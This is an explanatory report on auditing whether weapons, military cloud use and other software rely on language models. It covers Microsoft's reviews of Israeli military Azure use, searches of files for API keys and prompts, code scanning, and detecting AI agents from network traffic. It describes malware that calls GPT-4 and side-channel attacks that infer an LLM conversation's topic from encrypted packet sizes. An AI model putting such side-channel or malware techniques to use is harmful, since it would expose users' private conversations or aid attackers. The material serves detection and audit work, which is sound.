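| Vocabulary file | A short list of object names | A table of word pieces, with about 128,000 entries for Llama 3 | Developers can store the table inside the program |
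| Output layer | Scores for each object, and box positions | A score for every entry in the vocabulary | Developers can replace it with a layer for ten labels |

The output layer is usually the most informative. In Llama 3 8B it has about 525 million parameters (4,096 × 128,256), compared with 7,690 in the vehicle classifier. But a small output layer doesn't prove that the rest of the model is small or narrow, so the reviewer also has to look at the earlier layers.

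Those layers may also show where the model came from. If a developer trained only the new layer, the encoder's parameters will match the public copy of CLIP exactly. Light retraining usually changes them only slightly, while heavy retraining makes the match harder to find. Distillation leaves no match, because the smaller model learned only from the larger one's outputs. To rule out distillation, a reviewer needs the training records, including those that show who or what produced the labels.

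An inspection also covers only the files present that day. The A203 board has a slot for a removable solid-state drive, so a crew could swap one model for another between flights. A reviewer can record the hash of each approved file and check the files against those hashes later, if they are given access to the drone again.

Buyers can ask suppliers for information that they cannot find in the files. IANS reports that the chairmen of the two House committees want a standard for identifying the original model inside a product sold under another name. Such a standard would help with a classifier from a cooperative supplier, but not Ukraine's specialists, who had the Molniya's files only because its makers had not encrypted them. If the makers had encrypted the files, the specialists might have had only the board and an upper limit on the model's size.

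## Microsoft's 2025 review of the Israeli military's use of its services

In 2025, Microsoft had years of records on what the Israeli military had bought from it, but it could not look inside the software where the military used those purchases. Ukraine's specialists had the opposite problem, with a captured weapon but no records from the people who built it. In May and September, Microsoft announced quite different results from two reviews of the Israeli military's use of its services.

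### What the Associated Press found

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using commercial AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI in its wars in Gaza and Lebanon. Its reporters saw internal company data and interviewed six current and former members of the army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military, which can be true even if the military buys OpenAI's models from Microsoft.

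The company data showed heavy use of transcription tools, translation tools and OpenAI models after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but did not identify which OpenAI models. According to an intelligence officer, the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages that it had collected through mass surveillance. Staff could then check the results and the military's own targeting systems against each other. The officer also used Azure to search long texts for people giving each other directions, and the in-house systems could help find the places they mentioned.

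Israel's military built those targeting systems itself. Gospel suggests targets for strikes. Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, and an officer who used it said the evidence includes intercepted calls. A bad translation could therefore raise somebody's score. One officer described a near miss in which a machine confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and the grip of a grenade launcher. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first, and it could have put people talking about payments on target lists.

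The reporters could not trace any particular strike to a commercial model. An airstrike in Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother in November 2023. The military denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

A month before the Associated Press report, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* described a separate set of commercial records. In those records, translation made up about half of the military's average monthly consumption of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The split matters for an audit because translation and speech-to-text services are narrow components, while GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, and the best-described link to the targeting systems is through transcripts and translations.

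| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military bought translation, speech-to-text and GPT-4 through Azure | Documented in commercial records |
| Staff compared Azure's transcripts and translations with targeting systems | An intelligence officer's account |
| A machine translation nearly added people to target lists | An officer's account, which does not name the tool |
| GPT-4's output reached Gospel or Lavender | Inferred from the rows above |

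The last inference is reasonable, since GPT-4 is good at searching a long text for people giving directions, although older search software can do some of this too. The leaked records also list the air force unit that manages the "target bank", a set of databases of possible targets, as an Azure customer. They do not show what the unit used Azure for.

### Reading the usage figures

The Associated Press found that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI was nearly 200 times higher than before the attack. +972 Magazine reported a 64-fold increase by the same month. Much of the gap is probably due to different baselines, since +972 Magazine compared March with the month before the war, while the Associated Press appears to have used the week before the attack. That week was Sukkot, a Jewish holiday when many offices in Israel are closed or half empty. If both sets of records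 measure the same thing, usage that week would have been about a third of the month's average (64 ÷ 200), which is plausible.

Neither multiple shows how much the services were used. A unit that went from ten translated pages a week to 2,000 would show a 200-fold increase, as would one that went from 10,000 pages to two million. An auditor would want the underlying counts, broken down by service, because a steep rise in translation is not evidence of a rise in GPT-4 use. +972 Magazine separately reports that GPT-4 consumption after the war began was 20 times its pre-war level.

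### The first review

Microsoft responded in May 2025 with the findings of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm, which it did not name (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

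All of this evidence came from Microsoft's side of the connection. An employee might well know that a unit was buying translation, but would learn that a translated call had led to an airstrike only if somebody in the military told them. That person would normally have no reason to tell them and might be breaking the law by doing so.

Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what Israel's defense ministry does on other companies' clouds. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. The gap could be large, because about a third of the military's purchases in the records that +972 Magazine described were for air-gapped systems. Microsoft would have a record of those sales but, like Anthropic with Claude on classified networks, may have had no record of how the military then used the products.

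Microsoft also said in the statement that militaries usually use their own software, or a defence contractor's, for surveillance and operations, and that it had not supplied Israel with any such software. This is compatible with everything the Associated Press had reported, because a company can truthfully say that it did not build a targeting system even if translations from its services are among that system's inputs.

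### The phone calls in the Netherlands

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to a separate area within Azure. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. Three of the intelligence sources said the military had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza.

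The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters acknowledged that they could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. They equated the total to roughly 200 million hours of audio, which assumes 128 kilobits per second, a common rate for music files. Older mobile-phone calls need only about 13 kilobits per second, so the same space could hold nearly 2 billion hours of them. It could also have held drone video and no calls, because the size of a storage account limits how much data it contains but doesn't show what kind.

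Microsoft said it had not known that its services were being used to collect civilians' calls. The military first replied that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was helping it store or process data or had ever done so. Microsoft's own accounts soon contradicted at least the denial about storage.

### Why the second review came out differently

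On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, to examine the allegations. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told staff on 25 September that the investigators had reviewed financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, among other business records. They did not open the files of the customer, Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's privacy commitments forbid it. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry.

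The question was far easier to answer in August than in May, though the first review may also have been partly careless or dishonest. In May the reviewers were looking for harm to people in Gaza, which Microsoft's records would not directly show. In August they had a named unit, a type of data and a country, and a company can check in its own accounts whether a customer is paying for storage in the Netherlands.

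The rule at issue had also changed. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so storing the calls could violate them however the calls were later used. The investigators did not need to trace a recording to a target list. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access". Without those sources, the investigators might have seen nothing unusual in the same bills.

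The September finding therefore leaves the May finding about targeting largely unchanged. Some coverage went beyond Smith's wording. *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, states that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith said only that the review supported elements of the reporting, and he did not mention airstrikes.

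### What happened after the cut

Israeli officials played down the effect. They told Fabian that Unit 8200 had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing (*IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*). Another official told the Associated Press that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites a Guardian report that the military rushed up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands after the August article, possibly to Amazon.

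The cut was a poor test of what depended on the services. The unit had weeks of warning, so a lack of disruption could mean that the services had never mattered to operations or that the unit had already replaced them. The officials also had good reason to sound unconcerned.

The cut also applied to only some of the Israeli military's subscriptions, of which the Associated Press had counted at least 635. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the same work to another subscription.

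Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, left the company in May 2026. Microsoft announced only that he was "stepping down" (The National, 2026). Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* links his departure to an internal investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure, and reports that investigators also looked at other military units. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* likewise describes doubts at headquarters about the branch's reporting. If these accounts are right, they weaken the first review considerably, because it relied on interviews with employees, and those who knew most may have worked in that office.

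Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company's final account in June 2026, left the factual findings unchanged. It adds that Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but does not include the ministry's reply. Microsoft promised to make closer checks before signing national security contracts and to review how it manages employees' security clearances abroad. The clearance review may be more useful for audits, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may know exactly what a system does and be forbidden to tell the company's lawyers. The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data and that the summary did not mention the departures in Israel.

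Microsoft still supplies the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. The contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes expected the new contract to be smaller because military computing units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. As more work moves, Microsoft's records become a less complete source on the military's software links to AI models.

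On 7 December, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data regulator to investigate an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli military permits. According to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the groups relied on leaked technical logs that Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed. The groups say the logs show that Microsoft servers in the Dutch town of Middenmeer handle the app's monitoring, security and login functions. If so, the logs link a named program to specific functions and a specific server location, which is much more detail than anyone has published about Gospel or Lavender.

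### Supplier records as audit evidence

These records differ a good deal in how far they reach into a customer's system.

| Record | Example from this case | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A three-year, $133 million agreement that began in 2021 | That a relationship exists, and its size | Often, which services the customer used |
| Bill | Storage in the Netherlands; GPT-4's share of AI purchases | Which service, how much and in which month | Which program sent the request, and why |
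| Account name | "8200" and "Mamram", the army's central computing unit | Who probably controls the account | Whether other units share it |
| Support ticket | Unit 8200's request to delay maintenance that could affect "life-saving systems" | That something important depends on the service | What that something is |
| Service log | The permit app's logs from Middenmeer | Which function ran, when and where | What happened to the output afterwards |
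| Staff messages | Emails in the second review | What employees knew or suspected | Anything the customer kept from them |

The support ticket shows how suggestive such evidence can be. Unit 8200 filed it about two weeks after the October attack, and it establishes that the unit considered Azure important to operations. "Life-saving systems" could include a targeting system, but the phrase could equally mean rocket warnings or the search for hostages.

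None of the records in the table cover what happens after the supplier returns an answer. If a military program sends Azure a translation request, Microsoft can log the time, the account, the service and the length of the text. If the program then saves the translation in a military database, Microsoft's log is the same whether Lavender reads that database, an officer reads the translation and types a name into another system, or nobody reads it.

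Customers could make these records far more informative with little effort. If the military gave each program its own account, a bill for GPT-4 would show which program had called it, unless that program was relaying requests for others. Cloud services also commonly return an identification number with each answer. If a program stored this number beside the translation, an auditor could match Microsoft's log to the military's database line by line, then look up which other programs had read the entry. Microsoft and the military would both have to open their records to an outside auditor, and neither has done so.

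A supplier's records are even weaker as proof that a link is absent. An account with no GPT-4 charges is good evidence that no program called GPT-4 through that account. To extend this to the whole military, an auditor would need the same result for all 635 subscriptions and for any accounts with Amazon, Google and other suppliers. The auditor would also have to search the military's own servers for open-weight models that no supplier bills for.

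## Finding language-model calls in code and network traffic

When suppliers' records are missing or doubtful, a reviewer can examine the software by searching its files for signs that it calls a language model or by watching what it sends over the network. Researchers have tried both methods on civilian software, where they could count what they found and some of what they missed.

### Searching files for keys and prompts

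A program that uses a commercial language model normally sends an access key and a prompt with each request. If the developer wrote either of them into the program, anyone with a copy of the file can look for it. In 2025 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for malicious programs that call language models by searching files for these keys and prompts.

*LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes a search for language-model providers' API keys on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The team wrote patterns to match each provider's keys. OpenAI keys, for example, contained an encoded identifier that made them easy to recognise. In a year of files, the team found more than 7,000 that contained keys, and more than 6,000 different keys.

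Most of these files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, as Paganini reports in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (2025). According to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*, the team narrowed the search to files with several keys, because malware may carry spares in case a provider cancels one. They also searched for text structured like a prompt and had a language model rate each prompt for malicious intent. This led them to MalTerminal, a previously unknown program that uses GPT-4 to write ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

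The team found no sign that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack. AI-enabled malware seems to be rare outside research collections. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its customers' machines for 405 known samples and found 12.

An auditor would be more interested in the harmless files than SentinelLABS was. A translation app with a forgotten API key isn't malware, but it probably calls a language model. The hunt therefore can't be used to estimate an audit's false-alarm rate. It can't be used to estimate the miss rate either, because nobody knows how many programs on VirusTotal call a model.

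A key is weak evidence that a link still works. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein describes a smaller search of VirusTotal that found 647 different keys. Her team tested each one by asking the provider for information that requires a valid key, without sending a prompt. Only three worked. Some programs had probably never used the keys they contained. One Windows program held keys for three AI companies, most likely because it had stolen them from a developer's computer. About 62% of the keys had the format of Google's Gemini keys, but Google has long used that format for other services, such as Maps.

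A key that no longer works doesn't rule out a link to a model, since a newer version of the program may have a working one. Finding no key is even weaker evidence, because careful developers keep keys in a separate store that the program reads when it starts, and military developers are presumably more careful than most app developers. A search for commercial keys could also miss PromptLock, a ransomware program that Paganini mentions, because it runs an open-weight model from OpenAI through a local server. A search for prompts would be more likely to find it.

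Even a working call may have little influence on what a program does. After examining three similar data-stealing programs that called GPT-3.5 Turbo, Unit 42 described their AI features as "illusory". A reviewer who finds a call still has to trace how the program uses the model's answer.

### Searching source code

Reviewers who have the source code can search it for calls to a language model. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads code without running it and looks for nine kinds of badly written call. In one of them, the code requests a model without fixing its version, so the model it uses can change while the code stays the same.

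The tool found at least one of these flaws in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects. To measure its accuracy, the researchers checked a sample of 381 Python files by hand. About 91% of the flaws it reported were real, and it found about 72% of the flaws in those files.

An auditor can't use those percentages directly. The tool is designed to skip well-written calls, and because all 692 projects used language models, the study didn't test how often it would flag software that doesn't use them. A search for every call might do better, since it only has to recognise the call, not a mistake in it. But even on open code in a common language, this tool missed more than a quarter of the mistakes it was built to find, so a reviewer should be cautious about treating an empty result as proof that a system makes no calls.

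Compiled programs are harder to search than source code because the names that would help a reader are often missing or deliberately scrambled. Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with Android apps in *LM-Scout*. To find apps that used language models, they relied largely on app store descriptions and news reports, then checked the apps by hand. An auditor couldn't start that way if a system's documents were missing or false.

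They also describe five ways of connecting an app to a language model. In four of them, the app contacts a server run by its developer, which communicates with the model. The reviewer needs the server's code too, as with the hypothetical logistics tracker that passed maintenance notes to Claude.

### Why encryption leaves a pattern

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. This is called streaming. Encryption hides the text but not its length:

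size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Suppose each message has a constant overhead of 60 bytes and a model streams the words "The", "launcher" and "moved" in separate messages. Ignoring spaces, the messages are 63, 68 and 65 bytes long. Anyone watching the connection can subtract 60 from each size to get the length of each word. They can also time the gaps between messages, which depend partly on how quickly the model produces each token.

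In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much these patterns reveal. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 language models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted answers, and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing alone.

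They then estimated how well the classifiers would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, a classifier could identify 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, only about 1% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering, even if the classifier were set to find just 5% of the target conversations.

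The share of flagged conversations that were real targets depended heavily on which company hosted the model. With the classifier set to find half of the target conversations, every conversation it flagged with GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers would be a real target, compared with 0.4% on Microsoft's. McDonald and Bar Or warn that these figures are projections from much smaller tests. The model had the same name in both places, so the difference probably came from how each company delivered the text. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a pattern learned on one network will work on another.

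Providers can weaken the patterns by sending several tokens together or adding random padding to each message. OpenAI and Microsoft added padding after hearing about the attack. In a test on Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the classifier's overall score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, which means that much of the pattern remained.

Whisper Leak identified the topics of conversations. The experiment used only language-model traffic, so it did not test whether a classifier can tell that traffic from the traffic of a weather service or a video call.

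In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used 60,000 recorded interactions to train a classifier to identify which of ten models had produced an answer. It was right 97.7% of the time, averaged across the models. It had the same limitation, though, because it always chose one of the ten models and would have done so even for a video call.

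*MINT* (2026) compares generative-AI traffic with video streaming, using AI traffic recorded in a separate part of the network that carried nothing else. That is sensible for measuring the traffic, but an auditor has to distinguish AI traffic from other traffic on the same network.

### Telling a model from an ordinary service

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested whether they could distinguish programs that use language models from programs that don't. They wrote 12 AI agents for the test and compared them with nine ordinary workloads. Three of the nine were "behavioural twins", which each ran the same script as one of the agents and made the same connections at the same times, but to an ordinary service such as a catalogue of Python software.

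A rule based only on behaviour can't separate an agent from its twin. Canale and Soulis tried one that flagged any script that both made an encrypted web connection and ran commands on the computer. It caught nine of the 12 agents, but wrongly flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. A broader version covering any program caught ten agents and raised the same number of false alarms.

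Their own tool, Agent Detector, also checks which service each connection reaches. It runs on the Windows computer being checked, where it can identify the program that opened each connection. It matches the remote address against a list of language-model services, using the computer's record of recent name lookups and the address ranges that companies such as Anthropic reserve for their models. It found all 12 agents in most of its five runs and flagged none of the nine ordinary workloads.

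This result is promising, but it probably overstates the tool's accuracy. The tool found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing it fail on some of the same programs. Nine workloads are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because zero false alarms in nine would be compatible with a true rate as high as about a third. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 ordinary workloads with no false alarms.

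The tool can also stop recognising a connection while it is still open. Many language-model services share addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool can identify them only while Windows stores the name the program looked up. In one experiment, agents kept connections open to four such services for six minutes. The tool could no longer identify the connection to OpenAI after about a minute, or the other three after five minutes.

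This should be less of a problem on an isolated military network, where internal model servers can have fixed addresses of their own. If the list of servers is complete, a reviewer could match connections against those addresses throughout the audit.

### Five real links among 10,000 connections

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when real links are rare. Suppose five of a network's 10,000 connections carry requests to a language model. A test that detects 95% of real links and wrongly flags 1% of the other connections would produce about 100 false alarms and find about five real links.

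- Real links flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95

The test flags about 105 connections, of which about five are real links. At 20 minutes each, one person could check them all in about a week. If the same five links were among a million connections, the test would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and one person would need more than a year and a half to check them.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same accuracy and its errors are independent, it will flag, on average, about one of the 100 false alarms and 4.5 of the real links, leaving the reviewer five or six connections to investigate, most of them real.

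Two classifiers that look for streamed text could both misclassify a chat service that sends human messages in small pieces. Checking the service's address would be a more independent second test, although addresses can mislead too. Akamai, a cloud and security company, found malware whose traffic imitated requests to a language-model address. A reviewer who looked only at the form of the request would have counted it as a link to a language model.

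### Ten links to find

False alarms take time to rule out, but a missed link can make the audit's conclusion wrong. Suppose a system has ten links to language models and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. On average the search finds nine, and a report that lists nine links will look thorough even though one is missing.

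A second independent search with the same success rate would raise the chance of finding each link to 99% and the chance of finding all ten to about 90%, but only if the reviewer follows up everything that either search finds. Requiring two tests to agree makes sense when confirming a particular link, but a reviewer arguing that there are no links has to count a hit from any test and accept the extra false alarms.

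These searches can share a mistake, as the suppliers' answers about Claude can. If one of the ten links goes through a server missing from the reviewer's list of model services, every search based on that list will miss it.

Intermittent links need repeated checks. One of Canale and Soulis's agents called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. They scanned at random times and caught it in 15 of 40 scans. If scans are independent and the agent is working throughout, eight scans would all miss such an agent only about 2% of the time.

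Scans at regular intervals can do much worse than scans at random times. In the main experiment, both the scans and the agent's calls ran on fixed schedules. The tool caught the agent in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights, even though administrators can see more. The scans kept falling at nearly the same point in the agent's cycle, and in the administrator runs that point came just after the connection had closed. An auditor should therefore scan at random times or, better, log connections continuously.

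### What each search misses

| Kind of link | Search of files and code | Network monitoring | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an internal gateway with a neutral name | Finds a call to the gateway, but not what answers it | Shows traffic to the gateway | The gateway's settings and outgoing connections |
| To a model on the same machine | May find prompts or the software that loads the model | Sees nothing | Model files on the disk and programs in memory |
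| One that rarely runs | Can find the code even if it never runs | Misses it unless it runs during the check | Continuous logs, and tests that recreate the unusual conditions |
| Made during development | May find no trace | Sees nothing once development ends | Records of how developers wrote the code and labelled the data |

Canale and Soulis tested two versions of the gateway problem. Their tool reported an agent when the address of an unlisted relay was in the agent's settings, but missed it when the address was in the agent's code. A code search could find that address, but nobody would have reason to suspect a language model if it were something like "planning-service".

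The tool found an agent that used a model on the same computer, because the model's server used a well-known port. Both behaviour rules missed the agent because it made no outside connection. A developer can change the port, so a reviewer should also look for model files. Limits on the computer's memory rule out only the larger models.

Links made during development are the hardest to find afterwards. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used software that estimates whether a language model wrote the code. In active projects, the amount of code it flagged fell over time. Developers probably aren't using language models less, since Canale and Soulis cite an estimate that 22% to 29% of a large sample of GitHub projects already use AI coding agents. Newer models may write code that the detector can't distinguish from a person's. A reviewer shouldn't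 rely on such a detector to show that no model helped write a program.

### Which tests to combine

Three kinds of evidence complement one another well:

- a search of code, files and settings for prompts, keys and the addresses of model services
- a continuous log, kept on each machine, of which program contacts which address
- the request logs of the model servers and gateways

A code search can find calls that have not run yet. The connection log can show calls that the code search missed, and the servers' logs can show programs that neither the developers nor the reviewers had listed. If all three miss a link, it is usually for different reasons.

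The checks lose much of their independence if they all rely on the same list of model services. The team searching the code should therefore look for prompts as well as known addresses, and the team reading the connection logs should investigate any internal service that nobody can explain. A contractor's self-report adds little if the same contractor ran the code search. A software inventory lists installed products, so it will miss a short script that calls a model.

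Even together, these tests can't rule out a link made during development or by a person copying text, so the audit also needs development records and interviews.

Reviewers can also measure the share of links they find instead of assuming a figure such as 90%. Canale and Soulis gave their artificial agents invalid keys, so the model services refused every request and no prompt or data left the computer. Someone outside the audit team could plant 20 similar agents on a military network, including some behind neutral gateways and some that run once a day, and count how many the team finds. Even if the team found all 20, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%. At that rate, if the network had ten real links, the team would have only about a 22% chance of finding them all.
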